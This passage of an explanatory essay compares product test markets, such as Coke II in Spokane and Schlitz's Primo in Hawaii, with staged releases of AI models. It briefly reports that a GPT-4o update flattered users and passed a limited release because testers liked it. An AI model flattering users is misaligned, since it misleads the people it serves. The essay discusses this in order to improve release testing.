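Coca-Cola tried this in 1990, when it relaunched New Coke as Coke II in Spokane, Washington. The drink's market share rose to 4 percent early in the test, then fell back to 2.3 percent, and the company didn't extend the test to other cities. Waiting for repeat purchases probably saved it from an expensive mistake. But Pepsi cut its prices in Spokane, advertised more and challenged Coca-Cola's claims about the taste, so the result partly reflected how strongly Pepsi competed in that city.

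Test markets screen out many products that earlier tests approve, including about a third of those that passed the simulated store ASSESSOR. The evaluation of ASSESSOR judged success by test market results, so it doesn't show how well test markets predict national sales. Test markets are also expensive. The savings that ASSESSOR's developers reported averaged $1.2 million per client firm, largely from stopping weak products before they reached a test market.

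A limited release helps only if the company acts on what it learns. Schlitz had an unplanned test market in Hawaii, where it owned Primo, a brand with 70 percent of the islands' beer sales in 1971. Schlitz then stopped full brewing there and shipped in dehydrated wort, the liquid that brewers ferment into beer. Islanders complained about the taste, and Primo's share dropped to 20 percent by 1975. Schlitz restored full brewing in Hawaii that year, but Primo never regained its earlier sales. The company continued with its cheaper methods on the mainland.

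An AI developer can run a similar trial by giving a new model to a small share of users. If a full release would produce 10,000 dangerous answers a day, as in the earlier example, using the new model for 1 percent of requests would produce about 100. That is still enough to find the problem quickly if someone recognizes the answers as dangerous. A model is also easier to withdraw than a drink. OpenAI needed only about a day to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o. But developers can't recall copies of a model that people have downloaded.

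The GPT-4o update passed a limited release because test users liked the flattery. A staged release therefore needs measures that the developer did not optimize, such as the rate of harmful replies, which OpenAI tracked for GPT-5.6. It also needs to last long enough for the novelty to wear off, as a home-use test does.

Developers usually choose test users at random, whereas a test market covers a whole town. Random selection makes the comparison fairer, because the two groups differ only by chance. But test users scattered around the world may never talk to each other about the new model, and the developer normally keeps the old one available to everyone else. From a trial like that, Coca-Cola would have learned whether people bought New Coke, but probably not how angry they would be when the old drink disappeared from every shop.
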